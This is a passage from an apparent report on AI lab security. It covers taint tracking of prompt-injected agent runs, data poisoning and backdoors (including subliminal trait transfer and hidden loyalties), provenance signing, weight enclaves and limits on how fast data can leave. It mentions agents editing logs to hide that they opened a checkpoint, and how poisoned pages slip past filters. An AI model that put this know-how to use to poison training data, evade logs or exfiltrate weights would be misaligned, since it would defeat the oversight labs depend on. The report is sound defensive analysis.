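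Computing GIF requires access to a model's internals. In the researchers' tests, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters in place of one with 120 billion changed the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by at most 0.7 points. This would let a lab monitor agents that run on another company's model. But the theorem would then apply only to the small model, and the evidence about the large one would be purely experimental.

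### Reconstructing influence from the log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NeuroTaint, which runs after the agent has finished. It analyzes the log of tool calls, results, memory operations and the model's written reasoning to infer which untrusted source influenced which sink.

It first builds a graph of the run. When the agent saves something to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the source's label alongside it, so the label is still there if another session retrieves the note days later. For each sink, it then looks for text from the source, starting with the cheapest test:

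1. It adds a random marker to each source where it can, and checks whether the marker turns up in the sink.
2. It looks for sequences of characters that the source and sink share.
3. It compares their meanings, using a small model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. It repeats the comparison for separate pieces of the source, in case one malicious paragraph sits in a long harmless page.

A web page can also change the agent's choice of tool without any of its text reaching the sink. If the four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source in the history with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. This tests for implicit flows, but it relies on that prediction instead of running the agent again.

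Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Information flows from a source to a sink in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of its 13 misses involved repeated rewording or delayed reuse from memory. The other three involved a changed decision that left little trace in the text. Auditing a run took 0.25 seconds on average.

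NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928, against 0.522 for a baseline that Cai and colleagues call FIDES. The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES, because the baseline was probably a much looser version of it. Within one session, a system that joins every label in the conversation can't miss an exact copy, but the baseline missed 6 of the 15 cases in which NeuroTaint's exact marker reached the sink. It also reported nothing on four of the frameworks. A fairer comparison would credit the join rule with catching every flow within a session and then count its false alarms.

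NeuroTaint's results also depend on which model runs the agent. It found 94% of flows in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, but only 55% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger model stopping some attacks before they reached the sink, so those flows never happened. Recall, the share of flows found, is therefore lowered both by attacks the agent resists and by flows NeuroTaint misses.

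| Method | When it works | What it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive propagation | Before the agent uses an answer | Extra runs of the model | The answer's text comes only from the documents its label covers |
| GIF | Before the agent's action goes ahead | A model's internals | A bound on flow for very small changes to the prompt |
| NeuroTaint | After the run | A full log | None |

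A lab could reasonably let permissive propagation change a label automatically, provided it can tolerate the information that the label itself leaks. GIF and NeuroTaint are better suited to choosing what a person should review. For example, if an agent unexpectedly tried to open a checkpoint, an investigator could use NeuroTaint to find the document that probably caused it.

### The label of a checkpoint

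Training raises the same question with far more inputs. As in the earlier fine-tuning example, joining the datasets' labels means that only people cleared for every dataset can read the resulting checkpoint, and unendorsed web pages in the training data make the checkpoint untrusted.

The join can also be too permissive. If a lab trained a model entirely on public text, with published code and settings, the join of the input labels would be public. Anyone could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights. But the training run might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the lab would still want to keep the weights secret. It would have to add its own confidentiality label when the training program writes the checkpoint. With the decentralised labels described earlier, this is one more policy, owned by the lab.

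Replies inherit these labels too. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a coding assistant on all its internal repositories. Each engineer may read only some of the repositories, but the assistant could show them code from the others. If the company trains only on repositories that everyone may read, the assistant gets worse. Training a separate model for each combination of permissions could require 2^m models for m repositories.

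### Training separate parts on separate data

Tiwari and colleagues solve this by changing the model. They divide the sensitive data into security domains, such as one per repository. They then freeze a model trained on public data and train a small add-on, called an expert, for each domain. When a user sends a request, the server runs only the experts that the user may access.

They define the goal as a form of noninterference. Let D and D′ be two versions of the training data that agree on every domain in a user's access list a. The system must satisfy

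M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every request x,

where M_D(a, x) gives the probabilities of all possible outputs from a model trained on D. In words, the data that a user may not access can't change even the likelihood of any answer.

Even when experts are trained separately, the choice of experts can leak information. Many existing models with experts use a router that learned from all the training data which expert suits which input. Such a router could reveal something about a forbidden domain even when it picks only permitted experts. Tiwari and colleagues instead summarise each domain as a vector, compare the user's text with the vectors for permitted domains only, and pick the closest three. The server averages the three experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts that predicted the preceding text well.

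They tested the design on GPT-2 with 50 Reddit forums as domains, and on OPT, another early language model, with 79 code repositories. The figures below give the reduction in perplexity compared with the public model, for users who may access every domain.

| | Reddit | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 38% | 44–62%, depending on the language |
| One model fine-tuned on everything | 48% | about 75% |

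So separation lost about a fifth of the benefit on Reddit text and rather more on code. Users with fewer permissions gained less. For those with access to a single Reddit forum, the average reduction was only 11.5%, mostly because data from one forum seldom helps with text from another. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a separate model on everything a user could access.

The extra delay was at most 1.9%, even with 10,000 domains, assuming three GPUs run the three experts at the same time. Each GPU needed up to 13% more memory. The server could avoid the extra GPUs by merging the three experts into one, but perplexity on Reddit then fell by 29% instead of 38%.

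These are small models by current standards, and the method separates only the fine-tuning data. Every expert uses the same base model, so every answer still depends on the base model's whole training corpus. The separation also holds only while the experts run behind a server that checks permissions. Anyone who copies the base model and all the experts has a checkpoint whose label is the join of the labels on all the training data.

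The design is most attractive to a lab that wants to add sensitive material, such as customers' data or internal code, to a general model. It also makes mistakes easier to undo. If a contractor's dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, the lab can delete the expert trained on it and keep the others without retraining.

### When a model recites its training text

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. Tiwari and colleagues, who set out to prevent this, cite several studies in which a model's output leaked sensitive training text. Because of this risk, a checkpoint needs a label based on the data it was trained on. If a private key appeared in one of the training repositories, nobody could find it by reading billions of weights, and a few thousand test prompts might not bring it out. The only reliable warning would be that the repository was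 in the training data.

Inspection works well once a reply contains the key, because a program can compare each reply with a list of the lab's keys and block an exact match. It works less well when the secret is an idea, which the model can describe in new words. Most of NeuroTaint's misses likewise came from text that the agent had reworded or reused from memory.

Differential privacy limits memorisation by adding noise during training, so that no single example can change the model's behaviour very much. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies in which a moderate level of protection reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-2 models by 1% to 40%. Protecting a whole repository is harder than protecting a single example, because thousands of related examples may reveal the same secret.

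They suggest a middle course between this and strict separation. For any set O of possible outputs, let P(O) be its probability when the model trains on D, and P′(O) its probability when the model trains on D′, where D and D′ differ only in domains the user may not access. The rule would require

e^(−ε) ≤ P(O) / P′(O) ≤ e^ε.

If ε is zero, this is strict noninterference. A larger ε lets forbidden data have some influence, perhaps in exchange for better answers. Tiwari and colleagues leave building a system that meets this rule to future work, so a lab can't yet use the rule as a label for real checkpoints.

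### When a list of numbers carries a preference

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. This makes it harder to inspect for than memorisation, where an inspector knows what to look for. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a student model on the resulting numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "cat", although its training data contained no mention of cats.

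Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it in open models but found it uneven. For example, traits passed less well through chess moves than through numbers, perhaps because the small models often wrote illegal moves. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. Even if that is right, the effect matters to labs because LoRA is very common.

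One explanation involves steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state. Pushing the state in one of these directions makes the model show a trait more strongly. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the prompt pushes the teacher's state in some direction, which subtly affects the numbers it writes, and training on those numbers pushes the student the same way. Consistent with this, traits that steering could not produce, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, didn't transfer through numbers either. A steering vector from one model also predicted that model's own numbers better than another model's, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

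*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that the effect extends to skills. Training on unrelated data raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters to 59.8%, while the best steering vector raised it only from 27.3% to 48.8%, so a single direction doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. The paper also tested whether a backdoor could pass through numbers. The students in that test tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes and won 43.2% of games.

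Testing the student only for the teacher's trait could miss the largest change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that preferences for similar items rose together. Some of these related preferences rose more than the teacher's own preference.

### Should a label follow origin or content?

A label can depend on where data came from or on what an inspector finds in it. Subliminal learning is strong evidence for using origin. A reviewer who reads 10,000 lines of numbers will find nothing wrong, and neither will a program that searches for animal names or malicious code. An origin label still works because the join gives the numbers the label of the model that wrote them. If that model is untrusted, a training run that accepts only trusted data will reject its numbers.

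This rule also applies to the separate experts of Tiwari and colleagues. Suppose a team trains expert A on a secret repository, uses A to write practice exercises, and adds them to expert B's training data. If the team labels the exercises by content, the exercises may look harmless and enter B's domain as ordinary text. B then depends on the secret repository, and the noninterference guarantee fails for users who may access only B. Labelling the exercises by origin either keeps them out of B's data or adds A's restrictions to B.

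One argument for labelling data by content is that labels based on origin mark too much data as tainted. Labs use models to write, filter and grade training data, so a strict origin rule would soon give nearly every dataset the labels of several models. Most of that data probably carries no harmful trait. The rule would also treat all student models alike, although the evidence so far suggests that a student is at less risk when its base model differs from the teacher's.

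It is better to set the label by the data's origin and let people use its content as evidence for changing the label. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of data. If a model may output only "yes" or "no", the format limits what can get through, and somebody can approve the release in advance. If a reply might contain a memorised key, an exact search gives good evidence about that key but little about anything else. Reading a large file of numbers from an untrusted model gives almost no useful evidence, so a lab would do better to generate the numbers again with a model it trusts, just as permissive propagation reruns a model without the untrusted documents.

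Origin labels also fail when the lab trusts the wrong model. If a teacher model has an undetected backdoor, the numbers it generates get a trusted label and pass every check. When the lab discovers the backdoor, it has to find every student model that learned from that teacher, which it can do only if someone recorded which model generated each dataset.

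## Provenance records for datasets, code and checkpoints

A provenance record has to identify one exact dataset, still apply after somebody renames or copies the dataset, and be hard to forge. Software companies have worked on the same problem for years because they need to know which source code and libraries went into each program they ship. AI labs have borrowed most of their provenance tools from these companies.

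### Hashes, signatures, attestations and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash therefore identifies a checkpoint more reliably than a filename like "checkpoint_0412". Anyone with write access can put other weights under that filename, but those weights will have a different hash.

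A large model consists of many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends hashing each file separately and listing the hashes in a manifest. Several machines can then share the hashing, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. The hash of the manifest identifies the whole model.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash, but not who computed it. An intruder who replaces the weights can also replace the hash stored next to them. Digital signatures prevent this. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes.

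An attestation about a training run is a signed statement that lists what went in, what happened and what came out:

```
item:       checkpoint 0412, hash 7b19...
inputs:     web corpus, hash c40e...
            training program, hash 91fa...
step:       ran the program with settings file 2d77...
signed by:  the lab's training service
```

Attestations can also cover other properties, such as a benchmark score. For any attestation, CoSAI recommends that users decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature and read the statement.

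A lab also needs to know that nobody has quietly removed an attestation or rewritten an old one. In a tamper-evident log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is the hash function. Changing the fifth entry changes h₅ and every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. An administrator who controls the whole log could still alter the fifth entry and recompute everything after it. Somebody outside the administrator's control therefore has to keep those copies. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that physically allows each entry to be written only once. Neither method helps with an event that nobody logged.

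### A small lineage graph

Suppose a lab has two corpora, one of web text and one of customer-support dialogues, and a single training program. It runs the program on the web text to produce checkpoint 0412. Then it runs the program again on the dialogues, starting from that checkpoint, to produce a support model. The two attestations say:

```
web text + training program                     -> checkpoint 0412
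checkpoint 0412 + dialogues + training program  -> support model
```

The checkpoint has the same hash in both lines, so a program can link them into a lineage graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever the lab made from it.

The program finds which models were trained on a bad dataset by following the arrows forward. If the dialogues contain poisoned examples, it finds only the support model, and the lab can go back to checkpoint 0412. If the web text is bad, it finds both models. The same search works for a bug in the training program. The result is a list of models to test or retrain. It doesn't show how much the bad data changed each model, because training mixes the influence of all the examples.

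The search misses any model whose history has a gap, such as one trained on synthetic dialogues when nobody recorded which model wrote them.

The bad item in a corpus is often a single web page. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), Google's account of its own approach, left open whether a record should name only the dataset or cover every example in it. A hash tree makes it feasible to cover every example. The lab hashes each page, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Anyone with a page and 27 other hashes can then prove that the page was among 100 million in the corpus, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. This works only for exact copies, since even an extra comma changes a page's hash.

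To decide whether it may deploy a checkpoint, the lab follows the arrows backward and compares what it finds with a policy. The policy might require that:

- the file's hash matches an attestation signed by the lab's training service;
- every input, back to the original corpora, has a record, and the lab has withdrawn none of them;
- two people reviewed the source code of the training program;
- evaluators tested a model with exactly this hash.

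Suppose an engineer quantises the support model after the evaluators have finished, storing its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The quantised file has a new hash and no evaluation, so it fails the policy until somebody tests it. If a model passes the policy, its records are the evidence for endorsing it.

A model that has passed the check can fail it after the lab withdraws a corpus, so the lab has to repeat the check for models it is already serving. Chaudhuri and colleagues also recommend checking datasets before training starts, when a rejection wastes the least work.

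### When only reviewed code may open a checkpoint

Provenance records help people make decisions, and Google also uses them to control which programs may run. It does this through Binary Authorization for Borg, a control in the system that assigns work to machines in its data centres. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the control's policies require that several people approved the code, that an approved build system compiled it, and that tamper-evident records identify all the source code used. Google designed the control to guard against insiders, and against outsiders who take over an employee's workstation.

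A lab could protect a checkpoint in the same way:

1. The lab stores the checkpoint in encrypted form and gives the decryption key to a separate key service.
2. A loading program requests the key, and its machine sends an attestation with the hash of the code it is running.
3. The key service looks up that hash and checks that an approved build system made the program from reviewed source code.
4. If so, it releases the key to that program.

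Suppose a researcher adds a line to the loading program that copies the weights to a scratch bucket. The new version has a different hash and no record, so it never gets the key. She can submit it for review, but a colleague will see the extra line. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar rule for weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code could run.

The key service controls which program opens the file, but not everything the program does with it. If the approved program is a Python interpreter, the researcher can run an unreviewed script without changing the interpreter's hash, so the lab has to approve scripts and settings too. Google's policies cover some of this by preventing any one person from changing the configuration of jobs that host its services.

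### What SLSA became

In 2021 Google published a general version of its internal system as SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. It later gave SLSA to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The SLSA build levels rank how well a software producer protects the record of a build:

| Level | Requirement | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | An attestation describes the build | The job lists its own inputs, and whoever started it could falsify the list |
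| Build 2 | A hosted build service signs the attestation | The lab's training service writes and signs the list |
| Build 3 | The build service resists tampering | Whoever starts the job can't alter the list or reach the signing key |

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a separate track for how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). Tracks for the build environment and for dependencies were still in development. A lab can apply SLSA directly to ordinary programs, such as a training program or the service that loads checkpoints.

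Training runs fit the scheme less well than software builds, which usually follow a script and finish quickly. A large training run can last for weeks, and engineers may add data or code while it runs. Repeating the run to check the record is expensive, and Banerjee and Aarne note that the same inputs may not produce the same weights.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to record what a run used:

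- The software libraries that load data and save checkpoints can log each operation. This misses any file that a job reads by another route.
- The lab can search its storage logs, which cover every file access. The difficulty is working out which dataset or model each low-level entry refers to.
- The lab can run the job in a sandbox, where it has to declare its inputs and can't read anything else. This gives the most reliable record, but every team has to use the sandbox.

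In April 2024 Google was adopting SLSA for its models and exploring storage logs. Its catalogue already gave every version of a model or dataset a unique identifier and recorded its hash, owner, format and location. But Google's data records did not yet show whether somebody had tampered with a dataset, and the company was still looking into signing them.

### What model signing became

In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a free tool that signs and verifies models of any size and format (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). OpenSSF soon published a specification so that programmers could write compatible tools in other languages. CoSAI reports that since March 2025 NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue.

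Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and models, has a similar arrangement, according to a July podcast with the project's leader, Mihai Maruseac (OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?*, 2026). Kaggle's upload software signs a model, and its servers verify the signature. Maruseac hoped that frameworks such as PyTorch would one day refuse to load a model that fails verification, which would protect users who never check signatures themselves.

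Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious site altering a model only for users who verify the signature and know which signer to expect. CoSAI goes too far when it concludes that signing eliminates this risk completely. An impostor can put a valid signature on a fake model, and users may not recognize the impostor by name. On Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, Maruseac found several publishers of "Llama" models, only one of which was Meta. The others were security researchers showing that a name doesn't prove who published a model.

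Someone inside a lab can also tamper with a file before it is signed. Maruseac mentions an intern who sabotaged another intern's training job by corrupting a checkpoint, so that the job restarted from bad weights. Signing only the finished model would have put a valid signature on a damaged model. Google's signing library could sign every checkpoint, but Chaudhuri and colleagues left this off by default because hashing such large files can slow training.

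Signing also still mostly covers finished models. Google (2025) planned to extend it to datasets, and Maruseac still described that as future work in July 2026. The next major version is meant to put all of a model's attestations into one file, since a long chain of training steps can otherwise produce dozens of files. Developers had proposed putting each attestation on its own line, but then someone could delete a line without invalidating the others. A lab that looks only for records of failed tests would miss a deleted failure, so it is safer to require a record that the model passed.

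Maruseac eventually wants to load signed records from every step into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool for searching graphs of such records. Someone could then mark a dataset as withdrawn and get a list of every production model trained on it. He thought this might take a few years.

### How little poison a model needs

A lineage graph is most useful for corpora, because outsiders can attack a model most easily through its training data. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that about 250 documents could backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant even though the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

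Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the corpus. If the attacker needed 0.1% of it and each document had 1,000 tokens, they would have to plant 6,000 documents in the smallest training set and 260,000 in the largest. If 250 documents are enough for both, a larger corpus gives no protection, and the poison makes up about 0.0001% of the largest one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

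Filters are a weak defence against attacks that need so few malicious pages. If an attacker publishes 25,000 pages and a filter catches 99% of them, 250 get through. The attacker can also design the pages to look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned datasets got past defences even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was targeting.

An attacker who knows how a filter works can keep rewriting a page until it passes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest keeping the filters secret and splitting work on them between teams, so no single insider knows the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the teams down and may make the filters worse. They also suggest planting documents that the filter should catch. If these get through, somebody may have replaced or weakened the filter.

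### A staging area for outside data

Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would hold all outside data in a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Automated detectors would check anything a model might read, including code, images, audio and configuration files, for poisoning, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and other malicious content. Data that passes could then enter the internal systems, and the rest would be quarantined.

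The draft is inconsistent about what people have to review. In its overview, data stays in staging until both the detectors and human reviewers have finished. Under its detailed rules, people review only the data that the detectors flagged or couldn't process, and they may check just a sample of that. Only the narrower rule is practical for a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it means reviewers mainly correct false alarms and never see a poisoned page that the detectors miss.

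Thiergart and colleagues regard detection as unsolved and ask labs to fund research on it. They also want labs to record which detector version screened which data. When a better detector becomes available, the lab can rescan the old data and use its lineage graph to find any models trained on what the earlier version missed.

Records also protect the data after screening. If an insider adds 250 pages to a corpus that has already left staging, the corpus's hash will no longer match the one in the screening attestation. A training service that compares the two hashes will not start, even if it cannot recognise poisoned data.

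Checking samples of training data gives much weaker assurance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a review of a representative sample of the company's post-training data (the data used after the initial training on a large corpus). The review looked for conflicts with the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. It found nothing that existing checks hadn't already caught, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. This result is reasonable evidence that such conflicts are not widespread, but it doesn't show that there are none.

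### Recording everything a model learns from

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, proposes that labs keep a tamper-proof record of all the data used to train a model. The main threat it considers is a secret loyalty, where someone trains a model to advance one person's interests and hides this from everyone else. If AI systems do most AI research, such a model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

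Under the note's Plan A, a lab stops anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or instructions, audits models after training for hidden aims, and tracks all the training data. Plan B leaves out the tracking, and Plan C has only the audits. In January 2026 the note's author suspected, without giving evidence, that frontier companies were at Plan C. The author expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run because an attacker could add data that the auditors never see. Under Plan A, the lab can filter all the data before training and search it again if an audit finds something odd.

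A lab could implement the tracking by having the training program hash each batch of data it reads. A separate service would check that every example in the batch belongs to a screened corpus, add the hash to a log, and stop the run if any example doesn't belong. This would cover data that engineers add partway through the run, which a list of inputs written at the start would miss. The note also recommends extra care with data created during a run, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could design harmless-looking examples to push its weights in a chosen direction.

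Recording the data this way takes little storage. For a run with 500,000 steps, one SHA-256 hash per step takes up 16 megabytes, although the lab also has to keep the data, since it can't recover a document from its hash. Recording the model's changes would take far more storage. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights, gradients, settings and random seeds at each step, so that an auditor could check whether the data produced the final model. If the weights take up a terabyte, saving them 500,000 times would take 500,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to be a serious bottleneck and call for research on more practical methods.

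### Which weights produced this answer?

Even a perfect training record can't show whether somebody replaced the model afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly comparing the hash of each served model with that of the approved version, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without one, an attacker who controls the server could report the approved hash while running other weights.

Anthropic has instead worked on checking a model's outputs, and set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 to build a prototype that could tie them to a particular set of weights. *Previous goals*, its archive of targets it has met or changed, describes the threat as sophisticated attackers who modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own aims.

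On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic, the text that passes between its own systems and its models. It also reported that these signatures have already exposed one integrity fault, which it calls extremely rare and benign. The signatures allow a receiving system to detect changes made to a message in transit, but a signature alone doesn't show which weights a server used to generate the message.

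The prototype runs on the production systems that answer real requests and checks that their outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's update doesn't explain the method or give an error rate. The prototype might score the output tokens against the approved weights, as in the check for hidden weight theft described earlier. Anthropic has also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it now thinks there are several ways to gain high assurance and that the old name suggested only one.

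Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It plans to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. These records could support something close to Forethought's Plan A, but the goal doesn't specifically include recording every training example.

Agents will carry out much of that activity, and existing agent logs are a poor starting point. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported logs that were tamper-evident or backed by attestations. If an agent can edit its own log, it can delete the entry showing that it opened a checkpoint. The program that runs the agent's tools should therefore write the log and send it to storage the agent can't change.

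### Bad models with good records

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show that a model is safe. Suppose DeepSeek had kept perfect records for R1, the model trained on Pliny's malicious repositories. They would have listed real repositories, crawl dates, an approved filter and a reviewed training program, but users could still have bypassed the model's safeguards. CoSAI warns that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the data and the training. A signed test result has the same limitation, because a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

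An attacker who compromises a signer can also create false records. Suppose an intruder steals the training service's private key on 3 May, and the lab finds out on 20 May. The intruder can sign an attestation for a backdoored checkpoint and date it 12 April. The lab can detect the false date from the entry's position in the log, provided someone outside the service kept a copy of the log's latest hash from before the theft. The lab can still trust entries logged before 3 May, but it has to treat later ones as unsigned and trace the provenance records forward to find every model that depends on them.

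Short-lived keys reduce this risk. Sigstore, a free signing service that Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend for open models, can issue a key that expires shortly after use, so stealing it later gains a thief little. A thief might still steal the login that an employee or program uses to request a new key. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, where the login's owner can check for signatures they didn't make. A lab would probably want a private log for unreleased models, since the entries could reveal what it is training.

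New keys don't help if the attacker controls the process that uses them. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds is a better example of this than of a leaked signing key, which is what CoSAI cites it for. The intruders hid malicious code in the company's software updates before SolarWinds signed them, and the updates then opened backdoors at thousands of organisations. If intruders got into a lab's training service, they could make it sign a false list of inputs with its genuine key.

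A lab can make provenance records harder to falsify by requiring evidence from systems that different people control. If the training service lists only the web corpus as an input, but the storage system's log shows that the job also read an unknown folder, the lab should reject the checkpoint. Intruders would then have to compromise both systems and make their records agree. After a compromise, a company can usually rebuild ordinary software in minutes or hours, but repeating a large training run could take months, so a lab should keep older checkpoints whose records it can still trust.

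## Controlling access to weights at a boundary

Labels and provenance records work only if a lot of software handles every item correctly. A lab can depend on less software by giving one label to a whole environment, like the isolated cluster described earlier, and checking only what crosses the boundary. Anything leaving then needs a declassification, and anything entering needs an endorsement.

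### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft, written for RAND's highest security level, puts one boundary inside another. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 network, where a lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. This network can span several sites but has no connection to any outside network. The inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, which contain the systems that work on the weights directly. Systems that only send requests to a model stay outside the enclaves.

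An enclave has four main rules:

- It runs only programs that the lab has tested and signed, and blocks everything else.
- Nobody may use an interactive coding environment, where a researcher types a command, sees the result and types another.
- Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave per second.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model respond to deceptive text. In an ordinary lab, she might load a checkpoint and look at one layer, then change a line of code and look again, repeating this forty times in an afternoon. Under the draft, she would write the program outside the enclave, have it tested and signed, run it inside and receive a small result. Each change to the program would require new testing and signing.

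AI agents could try ideas faster because their experiments would run outside the enclave that holds the weights. A sensitive model would run inside the enclave and send out text, such as the code for an experiment. That code would run on confined machines in the outer network without the full human review that enclave code needs, but it couldn't read the weights of the model that wrote it. An experiment that needs those weights would still have to be tested and signed.

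The SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems, so a lab couldn't serve customers from it. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a lab close to fully automating AI research, whose models are worth more for its own research than for sale. If the lab also wanted to sell access to the same model, it would have to keep another copy of the weights somewhere less protected.

### Who may open the weights

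Anthropic introduced some similar controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what happens when an employee needs the weights:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. They write a justification for the request.
3. A second person approves it at that time.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

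An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't open the weights with it alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing their own two-person rule cryptographically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. They would also require two people with the highest clearance to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems. Neither scheme stops two people who collude, although a lab could make collusion harder by changing the pairs regularly.

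| | SL5 draft | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A proposal | In use |
| Main adversary | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Criminal groups and other attackers without a state's resources |
| Access to weights | Two people, one from the highest tier | A second person approves a temporary request |
| Code | Only tested and signed code in an enclave | Only approved programs on employees' devices, and extra review of sensitive code |
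| Outbound data | A hardware cap | Preliminary limits, with blocking of suspicious traffic |
| Outside networks | No connection | Isolation might eventually be necessary |

Anthropic's 2025 standard deliberately did not cover theft by insiders who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These are the people who use the approval system. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't claim that its controls would stop a determined insider.

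Requiring approval also works better for people than for programs. A server that answers customers reads the weights all day without approval for each read. The lab therefore needs to limit what the server can send in case an attacker takes it over.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte (10¹² bytes). Copying it out takes at least as long as its size divided by the outbound rate.

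| Outbound rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | About 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | About 4 months |
| 10 kilobytes per second | About 3 years |

The fastest rate is typical of a link at the edge of a data centre, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. At the slowest rate, the model would be three years old by the time the thief finished.

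A slow theft also gives the lab more time to notice it. Suppose the lab has a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, independently of the other days. A 12-day theft would go unnoticed 89% of the time, but a three-year theft would go unnoticed only about once in 100,000 attempts.

Anthropic calls its limits on outbound data preliminary and hopes to lower them until a thief would probably be caught before finishing the theft. It also says that setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic's approach depends partly on spotting unusual traffic, while the hardware cap in the SL5 draft should hold even if nobody notices the theft and the attacker controls every server inside the enclave.

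*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compression can shorten all these times, so a lab should base its cap on a file much smaller than its checkpoint.

The cap also has to apply to the total sent over all routes. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 10 kilobytes per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about four months instead of three years.

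All this assumes that the weights are far larger than the output the lab legitimately needs. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say a lab needs other controls if it doesn't hold. A cap of 10 kilobytes per second lets through 864 megabytes a day, or roughly 200 million tokens at four bytes each. That is plenty for researchers reading a model's answers, but it might not be enough for a large number of agents and would be far too little for a service that generates video.

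The output format also affects how many tokens a cap allows. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that chat services, which often send each token separately, add about 200 bytes of packaging to each one. The same cap would allow only about 50 tokens per second in that format, compared with 2,500 for plain text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, and sending out summaries of results instead of raw data. They don't specify caps because these depend on the size of the model and the attackers a lab expects.

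### Recomputing what a server sent

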